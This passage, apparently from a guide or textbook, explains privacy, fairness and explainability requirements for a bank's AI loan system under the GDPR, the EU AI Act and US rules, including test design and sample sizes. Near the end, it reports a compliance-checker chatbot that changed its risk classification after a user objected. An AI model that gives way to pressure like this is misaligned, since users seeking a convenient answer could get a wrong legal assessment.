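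A tester can't confirm the guarantee by examining the finished model, because the definition concerns what the procedure would have done with different data. Someone has to check the training code and the running totals. A membership-inference test, in which the tester acts as the attacker, can expose a failure but can't prove that the guarantee holds.

### What differential privacy leaves uncovered

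The differential privacy guarantee covers only the people in the training data. Even if the supplier used a very small ε to train the language model that summarises applications for loan officers, applicants' data could leak in four other ways.

Each prompt sends an applicant's file to the supplier. The bank could remove account numbers first and forbid the supplier to keep prompts or train on them. If the software records prompts for debugging, the log holds a second copy of the file and needs its own limits on access and retention.

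The system may also retrieve similar past applications and add them to the prompt, which could cause one applicant's summary to mention another's divorce. The bank could require the system to retrieve only documents that are about the current applicant and that the officer already has permission to open.

The model can also infer facts that the applicant never disclosed. If her file shows regular payments to a dialysis clinic, it might write that she probably has kidney disease. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this because the inference doesn't depend on her being in the training data. A separate requirement could cover it: "In a test with 200 fictional files that contain indirect clues to an applicant's health, religion or sexual orientation, no summary shall state or suggest the fact implied by the clues."

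Regulators are interested in AI products as well as in model training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that it had recently been engaging with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and related model training.

### Erasing someone from a model

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Deleting a borrower's row from the training data is easy, but doing so does not change a model already trained on it. The bank could retrain a small credit model in a few hours, but would then have to repeat its fairness and accuracy tests. Retraining a large language model for one person would be far more expensive.

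In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that requires less computation. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. With 8,000 borrowers in ten equal parts, an erasure request requires retraining only one model, on fewer than 800 records. However, each model learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy.

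Whether the bank must change the model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it doesn't, and that authorities must assess each model separately. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, even if nobody designed the model to reveal that information.

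A model counts as anonymous under the opinion only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The likelihood must be "insignificant" for every person in the data, so the credit model could fail the test because of the pilot alone.

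The EDPB considers that if the bank trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. If a bought model still contains personal data, the bank should have checked that the supplier didn't develop it unlawfully. Before signing a contract, the bank could require the supplier to name the sources of the training data and provide the results of its extraction tests.

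The opinion drew on 2014 guidance on anonymisation, which the EDPB is now updating. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. A credit model might be anonymous for an outside company but not for the bank, which holds the loan records needed to recognise someone. The model would no longer be anonymous for the outside company if that company was likely to pass it to someone who could identify a borrower. A contract that forbids identification can support technical protection, but the draft doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal ban.

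The draft also helps distinguish learning about a particular borrower from learning about borrowers in general. One of its tests compares what someone could infer about a person from data produced with and without that person's records. If the inference works equally well in both cases, it comes from the wider population. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, so a small ε would be useful evidence that a model is anonymous. In the draft's banking example, a lender uses patterns in old loans to predict that a new applicant will default. This inference doesn't by itself make the old data personal.

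The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the details may change. The GDPR may change too. In October, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this position would also amend the GDPR to say that developers may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the changes can't become law until Parliament and the member states agree.

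The bank can write its erasure requirement so that it works under either answer about anonymity:

> After accepting an erasure request, the bank shall exclude the person's records from all later training. If its latest assessment did not find the current model anonymous, it shall also replace that model within 30 days with one trained without those records. The bank shall repeat the assessment every year and after each retraining.

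The yearly repeat matters because attacks improve. The EDPB expects AI agents in particular to make it quicker and cheaper to identify people.

### Testing for discrimination with restricted data

The bank can't measure an approval gap between ethnic groups without data on ethnicity. But the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so the bank can compare men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably wouldn't avoid the prohibition, because the guesses would also be data about ethnicity.

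The EU AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this exception with Article 4a, which took effect in July 2026 and also covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

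All of them may use special categories of data only when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For those that are not providers of high-risk systems, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The same six safeguards apply to everyone.

| Safeguard in Article 4a | What it might mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Analysts try these first and record why they failed |
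| Technical limits on re-use, with strong security and measures such as replacing names with codes | A separate store that the credit model's training software can't read |
| Strict, documented control of access | Three named analysts, and a record of each time they open the data |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | The bank compares the identity vendor's results by ethnicity itself |
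| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The bank deletes individual answers and keeps only group totals |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | An entry in the bank's record of data processing |

These safeguards make it difficult to test for fairness repeatedly. The bank wants to measure its approval gap every quarter, but it has to delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected a bias. It may have to collect new data and justify their use again for later tests. The ban on access by other parties also makes it hard for an outside auditor to check the figures. Article 4a does not oblige applicants to state their ethnicity, and those who volunteer it may differ from the rest.

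The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The bank developed its own credit model, so it is a provider and will have a duty to examine its data for bias. Article 4a expressly creates no duty to test for everyone else it covers, including deployers of high-risk systems. Discrimination law still applies to them, but a company that does not want to find bias can choose not to test for it.

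In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had criticised the European Commission's original draft. They supported a broader exception in principle, accepting that undetected bias could do more harm than the use of sensitive data to find it. But they wanted "strictly necessary" restored where the draft had replaced it, with "necessary" in one place and "necessary and proportionate" in another. They also asked the Commission to give examples, to limit the exception outside the high-risk class to sufficiently serious risks, and to clarify whether the article created a duty.

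The final text restored the requirement of strict necessity and made clear that there was no new duty. It addressed the other two points less fully. A recital in the regulation's introduction gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. The article specifies which kinds of bias justify using the data, but not how serious the likely harm must be. A company with a low-risk product must therefore make that judgement itself and be ready to defend it to a data protection authority.

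### When protecting privacy weakens fairness or explanations

Differential privacy may make the bank's model less fair, even if the bank has all the data it needs. Suppose the bank publishes the number of defaults in each group and adds random noise that raises or lowers each count by an average of ten, which gives an ε of 0.1. An error of ten changes the default rate by 0.2 percentage points in a group of 5,000 borrowers, but by ten points in a group of 100.

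Something similar can happen in training. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained models to classify the gender of people in photographs. The models were less accurate for darker-skinned faces, and differential privacy widened the gap. Both the noise and the cap on each record's influence contributed, the cap because a model often has to change more to fit unusual records. The effect depends on the data and the amount of noise, so not every private model will be unfair. But the bank should run its fairness tests on the version it will use, not on one trained without the noise.

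Explanations can also weaken privacy. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) tested this with membership-inference attacks in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They found that some explanations could reveal whether a person was in the training data, particularly explanations based on how sharply a model's output responds to tiny changes in its inputs. Methods that work like LIME appeared more resistant.

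The bank's decision letters carry less risk than a service that lets anyone request thousands of explanations, because each applicant receives one letter about her own data. The risk would rise if the bank justified a refusal by describing a similar borrower who had defaulted. The bank could require that no explanation contain another person's record, and could limit how many applications one person may submit in a month.

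A ban on showing applicants other people's records would still make it harder for them to check what the bank tells them. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, the court's expert wanted the customer to see other people's scores for that purpose. The bank could instead let an auditor compare the explanations with the full records and publish how many were wrong.

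## Turning legal duties into requirements

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a bank that builds a credit model to examine its data for bias. It doesn't specify which groups to compare, how large a difference matters or how to correct one. If an engineer copied the article into the loan system's requirements, testers would have nothing to measure. Someone first has to interpret the article for this system and record the interpretation so that lawyers, testers and regulators can check it.

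### What Articles 9 to 15 and 86 require

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits them into 87 requirements of three kinds. Risk requirements deal directly with something that can go wrong in an AI system, such as unrepresentative data. Process requirements oblige a company to set up or run a procedure, and documentation requirements oblige it to write or disclose something. The paper does not classify Article 86, on the right to an explanation.

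| Article | What it requires | What it mainly concerns | Risk / process / documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life, and testing against thresholds set in advance | The whole system | 0 / 18 / 0 |
| 10, data | Relevant and representative data, and a search for bias | The model's data | 11 / 7 / 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | A file that demonstrates compliance | Paperwork | 0 / 3 / 3 |
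| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs of events | The system | 0 / 7 / 1 |
| 13, transparency | Outputs that deployers can interpret, and instructions that describe the system's limits | Paperwork, and the system's outputs | 2 / 0 / 14 |
| 14, human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system, and who know the danger of trusting it too much | The system, including its users | 8 / 4 / 0 |
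| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each | The model and the software around it | 6 / 1 / 1 |
| 86, explanation | A clear account of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | The whole system | Not classified |
| Total | | | 27 / 40 / 20 |

Only 31% of the 87 requirements deal directly with AI risks, while 46% concern processes and 23% documents. But Article 9, which consists entirely of process requirements, obliges the provider to look for all known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Schnitzer and colleagues also listed 40 risks that the articles imply. The list leaves out some familiar ones, such as a model receiving data unlike its training data, as the credit model would in a recession. A bank that used the list as a complete checklist could therefore fail to comply with Article 9.

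The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The four people who sorted the requirements worked in AI engineering and research at the same institution, and lawyers might have sorted them differently. The four also agreed least about which requirements were risk requirements.

The GDPR right to an explanation mainly concerns automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right. At the bank, Article 86 matters most to applicants whom a loan officer refused after seeing the model's estimate. The bank could comply with this requirement: "When such an applicant asks for an explanation, the bank shall state that the officer saw a model's estimate, whether the estimate counted against the applicant, and the officer's main reasons."

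### From Article 10(2) to a test

Article 10(2) requires data management that suits the system's intended purpose. This must include examining the training, validation and test data for biases (point (f)) and taking appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any that are identified (point (g)). The relevant biases are those likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

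The bank can start by splitting this text into single duties. Schnitzer and colleagues did this using rules based on the ISO/IEC/IEEE requirements standard. Each "shall" begins a new requirement, and each item in a list inherits the subject and verb of its introductory sentence. This gave them 111 candidate requirements. They then removed 24 that placed no duty of their own on a company: four from Article 8, which only says that the later articles apply, seven permissions, six statements about the European Commission and other bodies or about the Act itself, and seven introductory sentences.

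These rules turn points (f) and (g) into one requirement each. The bank should split (g) further, because it could detect a bias and do nothing about it. Examining data for bias and detecting bias are nearly the same task, so the bank has three duties: to look for biases, prevent new ones and reduce any it finds.

The next step is to identify who has these duties. Article 10(2) sets requirements for "data sets" without naming who must meet them, but Article 16 of the Act makes the provider responsible for a high-risk system's compliance. The bank is the provider of its own credit model, so it has these duties.

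The bank still has to interpret several terms. "Discrimination prohibited under Union law" is the easiest to interpret, because the consumer credit directive names the prohibited grounds. The Act does not define "bias", so the bank's lawyers and data scientists have to agree on a meaning. They might decide to check whether any group makes up a much smaller share of the data than of applicants, and whether the data lead the model to misjudge a group's risk. A regulator or court may later disagree with this meaning, which is a good reason to record who chose it and why.

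The system's purpose determines which data are suitable. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider writes in instructions, promotional material and technical documentation (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026, *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*). If the bank advertises loans for the self-employed, it can't defend a dataset of salaried borrowers by citing an internal memo that says the model is for salaried customers.

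The phrase about outputs that influence future inputs also applies to the loan system. Suppose the model overestimates the risk of applicants over 60. The bank refuses many of them and never learns that they would have repaid, so the next model is trained on even fewer loans to that age group. The data scientists can't correct this by studying the existing records more carefully, because refused applicants have no repayment records.

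With these decisions made, the bank can write requirements that include acceptance criteria:

> Before the bank uses a newly trained credit model, its data scientists shall compare the training, validation and test data with the past year's applications. In each dataset, the share of women, of men and of each age band shall be at least 80% of that group's share of applications. The average estimated risk for past borrowers in each group shall be within one percentage point of the group's actual default rate. If either check fails, the data scientists shall correct the data, retrain the model and repeat both checks. The bank shall approve a randomly chosen 5% of applicants with an estimated risk between 12% and 15% and include their loans in later training data.

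The second requirement is meant to prevent new bias. If 2,000 applicants a year fall into that range, the bank will make 100 loans that it would otherwise have refused, and should expect 13 or 14 defaults. Its lawyers would have to confirm that lending rules allow this.

The Act does not specify any of these numbers. Article 9 requires the provider to set thresholds before testing but lets the provider choose them, so the bank has to record its reasons for choosing 80% and one point.

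Suppose women submitted 45% of last year's applications but received 30% of the 8,000 past loans in the training data. Their share of the loans is 67% of their share of the applications, so the data fail the first check. The data scientists could count each woman's loan 1.5 times and each man's about 0.79 times, which raises women's share to 45%. The data would then pass but contain no new information about women.

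The second check is harder to pass by arithmetic alone. Suppose the model estimated an average risk of 7% for women, whose actual default rate was 5%. If the estimate falls to 5.6% after the reweighting, the error shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.6, which is within the limit. The data scientists would have to estimate each loan's risk with a model trained without that loan. Even with all 2,400 women's loans, the default rate has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the bank could hardly check a stricter limit.

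### Keeping the trace

The bank can now link the law to the evidence:

| Link | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| Law | Article 10(2)(f) and (g) of the AI Act, as in force after the July 2026 amendments |
| Addressee | The bank, as provider of the credit model |
| Interpretation | The two meanings of "bias", who agreed on them and why |
| Purpose | Consumer loans for adults who apply online, including the self-employed |
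| Requirement | The text above, with a version number and the reasons for each threshold |
| Test | The program that runs both checks, and the versions of the data and model |
| Evidence | First run: women at 67% of their share of applications, risk overestimated by 2 points. Second run: 100% and 0.6 points |

The bank should keep the results of the failed first run. Point (f) requires an examination, and a record of a bias that the bank found and corrected is better evidence that it carried one out than a single perfect result.

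The trace also shows the limits of the duty. Article 10 concerns data, so the bank could meet both points while its loan officers approve 70% of one group and 58% of another. The limit on the final approval gap must be based on a different law, such as the ban on discrimination in the consumer credit directive.

A trace can become outdated when the law changes. In July 2026, Article 4a, on using sensitive data to find bias, replaced Article 10(5), so any requirement that cited the old paragraph became outdated. Three of the 40 risks that Schnitzer and colleagues listed came from Article 10(5), so their count for Article 10 is also out of date.

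A trace can contain mistakes from the start. In *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, Fabiano (2026) documented links between the AI Act and related laws in a collection of 14 legal instruments. Checking each link from both ends revealed six incorrect article references, three inaccurate legal descriptions and one case where two published descriptions of the same link differed. The bank could also check its own trace in both directions, going from the law to the tests to find duties that nobody tests, and back from the tests to find thresholds that nobody can justify.

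### A ready-made mapping from duties to checks

A bank can take some of its checks from *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025), which groups the Act's duties under 11 headings and lists ways to verify each one. The checks come from standards, an audit manual, the GDPR and research papers. Each check is either a control, which establishes that a safeguard, procedure or document exists, or a test, which measures how something behaves. It also has one or more targets: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

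Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. This broadly agrees with the finding that most of the Act's requirements concern processes and documents. But it leaves some of the loan system's main problems untested:

| Quality | Tests in the mapping | What could still go wrong at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Looking for groups missing from the data, and applying fairness metrics across protected groups | Neither test targets the final product, so a gap caused by loan officers could go unnoticed |
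| Explainability | Checking that the system explains outputs with recognised techniques, and that visual tools highlight relevant parts of the input | A SHAP chart could pass even if applicants can't understand it |
| Privacy | Checking that the company encrypts stored and transmitted data | The trained model could still reveal facts about past borrowers |

The mapping does include a control on plain language, which the SHAP chart might fail. Buscemi and colleagues say the mapping isn't exhaustive and that other interpretations are possible. Their example is a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. That system makes no decisions about applicants, so the example offers little help with fairness. The bank could start with the mapping, then ask for each duty whether the suggested check could miss a failure elsewhere in the loan system.

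### When the duties apply

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as the bank's credit model, from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the main reasons for the delay were that standards and guidance were late and that the national authorities that would supervise companies were not in place on time.

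Some existing systems will have longer to comply. If the bank puts its credit model into use before 2 December 2027, the requirements will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether retraining the same kind of model on newer data counts as such a change, so a bank that relied on this exception would be taking a risk each time it retrained. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

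It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The regulation postpones only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in none of them, so on a literal reading people have had the right since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems that way are in the postponed sections. The bank would be safer to explain its officers' decisions now than to count on the delay. Its GDPR duties and the ban on discriminatory lending don't depend on these dates.

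### Where the harmonised standards stand

Harmonised standards are meant to supply much of the detail that the Act leaves out. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits a reference to it for the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it complies with the duties the standard covers.

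The first of these standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, reached that stage in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It can help the bank show that it has sound procedures, but it doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable in a dataset.

The standards closer to Articles 9 to 15 are unfinished. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public website on quality and standards, lists those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still in development. It also lists prEN 18283, the planned standard on bias, which would be most relevant to the worked example. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their members for comment in May. iTeh Standards lists the cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, for publication in January 2027.

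CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard when the earlier consultation has a positive result. Any comments from that consultation will be dealt with in the next version. This should produce standards sooner, but companies may have to follow a first version with known problems. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

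The bank shouldn't wait for the bias standard before setting its thresholds, because it needs time to collect data and run the checks. It can replace the 80% limit later if the standard contains a better one.

### How US rules differ

In the United States, the rules on explaining a refusal are older and more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

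An engineer can turn these duties into a requirement with little interpretation: "Within 30 days of receiving a completed application, the loan system shall send each refused applicant the main specific reasons for the refusal." A tester can check the dates in the records, then rerun a sample of refused applications and compare the factors that most affected each decision with the reasons given in the letter.

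The applicant may still learn less from such a letter than from a European one. If a credit bureau has confused her with someone else, a US lender might write only "excessive obligations in relation to income", without mentioning the €450 a month. But another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help her find the mistake. It requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. A US version of the loan system would also need a requirement for this notice.

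Federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact rules, so a lender that based its five-point limit on those rules may now have to justify the limit by state law or its own policy. The law still forbids the lender to treat applicants differently because of their sex or race, so it would need to check its own rules and models for direct discrimination.

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but replaced it with SB 26-189 before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies that use AI in lending and other important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact, and give people reasons for an adverse decision and a chance to appeal. Lenders that had already written requirements for that law had to review them against the new one. The review would be much easier for a lender that had linked each requirement to a specific legal provision.

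California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including lending. Businesses must notify consumers before using the technology on them, and consumers can ask how it reached a decision. They can also opt out, unless an exception applies, such as a right to appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

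The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The bank could make these conditions a requirement for its loan officers. If the officers approved or refused applicants without opening the applicants' files, the bank could not rely on the officers' involvement to avoid the rules. However, the California privacy law behind the rules exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy, so the rules may not apply to much of a bank's data on loan applicants. An employer that screens job applicants would not have this exemption.

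### Software that writes the requirements

Splitting legal text and linking it to a system is slow work, and researchers have begun to automate it. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues evaluated TERE4AI, an open-source tool that stores the AI Act as a knowledge graph. To build the graph, they used a program to divide the Act into articles, paragraphs and points. A language model then extracted the individual duties, permissions and exemptions, and a second model from a different company accepted or rejected each one. Article 10(2) produced ten entries, two of them about bias.

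To produce requirements for a particular system, TERE4AI reads its documentation and proposes facts about the system, each with a supporting quotation. A person can correct these facts before fixed rules determine the system's risk level. A language model then writes requirements that cite the relevant parts of the Act. TERE4AI therefore automates the splitting, the link to the system's purpose and the trace back to the law.

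In November 2026, the researchers ran it on two open-source systems, one that ranks job applicants' CVs and one that analyses medical scans. It produced 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics rated 37 of them, all drawn from Articles 9 to 15. They scored each requirement from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and clarity, and marked yes or no for whether it was specific to the system.

| Criterion | Rated highly by a majority (4 or 5, or "yes") | Agreement among experts (Krippendorff's alpha) |
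|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 of 37 | −0.13 |
| Complete | 37 of 37 | −0.12 |
| Clear | 35 of 37 | 0.16 |
| Specific to the system | 36 of 37 | 0.15 |

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The values are low mainly because the experts gave almost everything a 4 or a 5. One expert might give nearly every requirement a 5 while another gives mostly 4s. The ratings show that the experts found few serious faults, but they don't show which requirements were better.

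They also don't show that the requirements were legally correct. The experts weren't lawyers, and they compared each requirement with the passages it cited. Nobody rated whether TERE4AI had cited the right passages or missed any. A tool that reworded the Act and inserted the system's name might also have scored well, but the study included no simpler tool for comparison. A sixth expert was less satisfied, scoring 9 of 17 requirements below 4 for clarity. This expert rated only part of the sample, and the researchers left those ratings out of the main results.

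The evaluation found some weaknesses. TERE4AI found values for only six of the 44 facts it looked for in the CV tool's documentation and five in the scan tool's. All five experts agreed that the CV tool was high-risk, but only three agreed that the scan tool was. Some requirements came from provisions that apply only under certain conditions, and TERE4AI did not check whether those conditions held. The two least clear requirements had descriptions of about 300 and 350 words. Some experts also noted that subjective wording left unclear how much a company had to do and how anyone could verify it. At the bank, people would still have to decide what "bias" means and choose the 80% and one-point limits.

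The second model did not help find weak requirements. Its ratings for correctness and completeness always matched those of the experts' majority, but so would those of a program that always gave a high rating. For clarity and specificity, its ratings matched less often than such a program's would have.

Many companies may instead turn to online compliance checkers, where they answer questions about a system and are told which parts of the Act apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, September 2026) assessed 12 of these checkers. Ten covered prohibited practices, and ten covered the classification of high-risk systems. But only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, and none of the six that used branching questionnaires covered any of those articles. A bank could learn from such a checker that its credit model is high-risk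 without learning that it must examine its data for bias.

The researchers also collected 48 reports by running six imaginary systems through eight questionnaire-based checkers. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained uncertain or conditional wording. Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 did not give an instruction. Most of those 168 stated a legal duty without explaining how to meet it. Some caution is reasonable, because legal duties depend on facts that a short questionnaire can't collect. But the reports often left out which missing fact would settle the question.

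These figures measure coverage and wording rather than legal accuracy, since Tao and colleagues did not try to establish the correct answer in every case. A checker designed only to classify systems may also need to provide nothing more than a risk level. Still, they found some clear errors. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when run on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The objection was correct, but a user who wants a lower risk level could press a chatbot in the same way. None of the 12 checkers verified that a user's answers were complete and consistent before reaching a conclusion.

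## Testing the requirements on the model and on the whole system

The bank may learn from a compliance checker that it has to test its loan system, but the checker can't run the tests. For each quality, the bank needs at least one test on the credit model and one on the rest of the system.

| Quality | Test on the model | Test on the whole system | What only the system test can find |
|---|---|---|---|
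| Fairness | Compare groups' estimated risks, and change only a protected characteristic | Compare final approval rates, and send in matched applicants | Officers who treat identical files differently |
| Explainability | Change the inputs that an explanation names, and see whether the estimate moves | Give readers letters with known errors, and count who finds them | An accurate letter that applicants can't use |
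| Privacy | Try to work out who was in the training data | Search every store for a test applicant, before and after erasure | Payslips in a server log |

### How many applicants a fairness test needs

The simplest fairness test compares two approval rates. They will differ a little by chance, so the tester needs enough applicants to tell a real gap from noise. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. With two groups of equal size and true approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is

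*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the given size (the power). For approval rates of 30% and 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 people per group.

If one of the groups makes up 5% of applicants, the bank needs about 25,000 applications to find 1,250 members of it. If the bank compares the group with all other applicants instead of an equally large sample of them, it needs only about 625 members of the group, or 12,500 applications. A bank that receives 5,000 applications a year would still need two and a half years to collect that many.

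These figures are for detecting any gap, but the bank's requirement allows a gap of five percentage points. To show that a gap exceeds this limit, the tester subtracts 0.05 from the difference before squaring it. If the true rates are 70% and 58%, the tester needs about 730 people per group. If they are 70% and 64%, the gap is only one point over the limit, and the tester needs about 35,000.

A test may find no breach only because it had too few applicants. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the test, so that they must show the gap is below the limit. A small sample would then count against the bank rather than in its favour. With a true gap of two points, the bank would need about 3,700 people per group to pass.

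Some groups are too small for a comparison of rates. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a group a system must refuse before the difference counts as evidence of bias. If the bank refuses 40% of applicants overall, it has a 6.4% chance of refusing all three members of a group of three without any bias. A test at the 5% level therefore could not detect discrimination against that group, even if the bank refused all three.

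### Refused applicants have no repayment record

Comparing error rates between groups takes more data than comparing approval rates. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates, the measure behind equal opportunity. A lender has a worse problem, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that collecting this information may not be feasible.

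Testing only on approved applicants can't reveal an equal-opportunity gap, which is a difference between groups in the share of good borrowers who get a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap measured this way is always zero. Everyone in such a sample got a loan, so the share is 100% in every group.

In the earlier example of conflicting fairness criteria, 87% of the people in group A who would have repaid got a loan, but only 70% of those in group B did. A test on only the approved applicants would miss this 17-point gap.

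The bank's records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so they are consistent with a wide range of gaps between the groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay. In group A, 610 borrowers repaid and 300 applicants were refused. In group B, 350 repaid and 500 were refused. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, both rates are 100% and the gap is zero. If everyone refused in group B would have repaid and nobody refused in group A would have, the rate is 41% for group B and 100% for group A.

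More years of the same records wouldn't narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) makes this point about a different measure, the average size of a model's worst errors. To narrow the range, the tester has to make an assumption about the missing outcomes or obtain some of them. The tester could assume, for example, that refused applicants' odds of repaying are between half and twice the odds for approved applicants with the same data. If half of those approved applicants repaid, then between a third and two thirds of the refused ones would have.

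Lenders can also use a second model to fill in the missing outcomes for refused applicants, but its mistakes can look like unfairness or hide it. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in the estimated share of a group that would repay equals the group's refusal rate times the average prediction error among those refused. Suppose the second model underestimates repayment among refused applicants by two percentage points in group A and by 20 in group B. If the refusal rates are 30% and 50%, the estimates for the whole groups are too low by 0.6 and 10 points, so the comparison between them is wrong by 9.4 points.

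Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing a credit model only on previously approved clients overstates its performance, because those clients looked the safest. The best remedy is to lend to some applicants whom the bank would normally refuse. The researchers had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. They found that guessing the outcomes of refused applicants had only modest potential to improve a model, while correcting for those applicants when evaluating it was much more promising.

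The bank already plans to approve a random 5% of applicants whose estimated risk is between 12% and 15%. When it estimates equal opportunity, it can count each of those loans as 20 applicants. But the loans provide no data on applicants above 15%, so the bank should either limit its claim about equal opportunity to applicants below 15% or lend to a few applicants above it.

Choosing cases carefully can make a small number of outcomes more useful. Mansouri hid known loan repayments, then recovered about 16% of them, starting with those that would most reduce the uncertainty. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large errors, compared with 16% for a random choice. A bank might recover some outcomes without lending if a credit bureau has records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders. The experiment treated the recovered outcomes as exact and didn't measure fairness,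 so a bank shouldn't expect the same improvement in a fairness test.

### Changing only the protected characteristic

Comparing rates can't show whether a protected characteristic changed a particular decision. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced a tool called Themis that checks this by experiment. The tester supplies a program and a list of its inputs with their permitted values. Themis then does the following:

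1. It invents an applicant at random and records the program's decision.
2. It changes only the protected characteristic, trying each other value until the decision changes or no values remain.
3. It counts the applicant if the decision changed.
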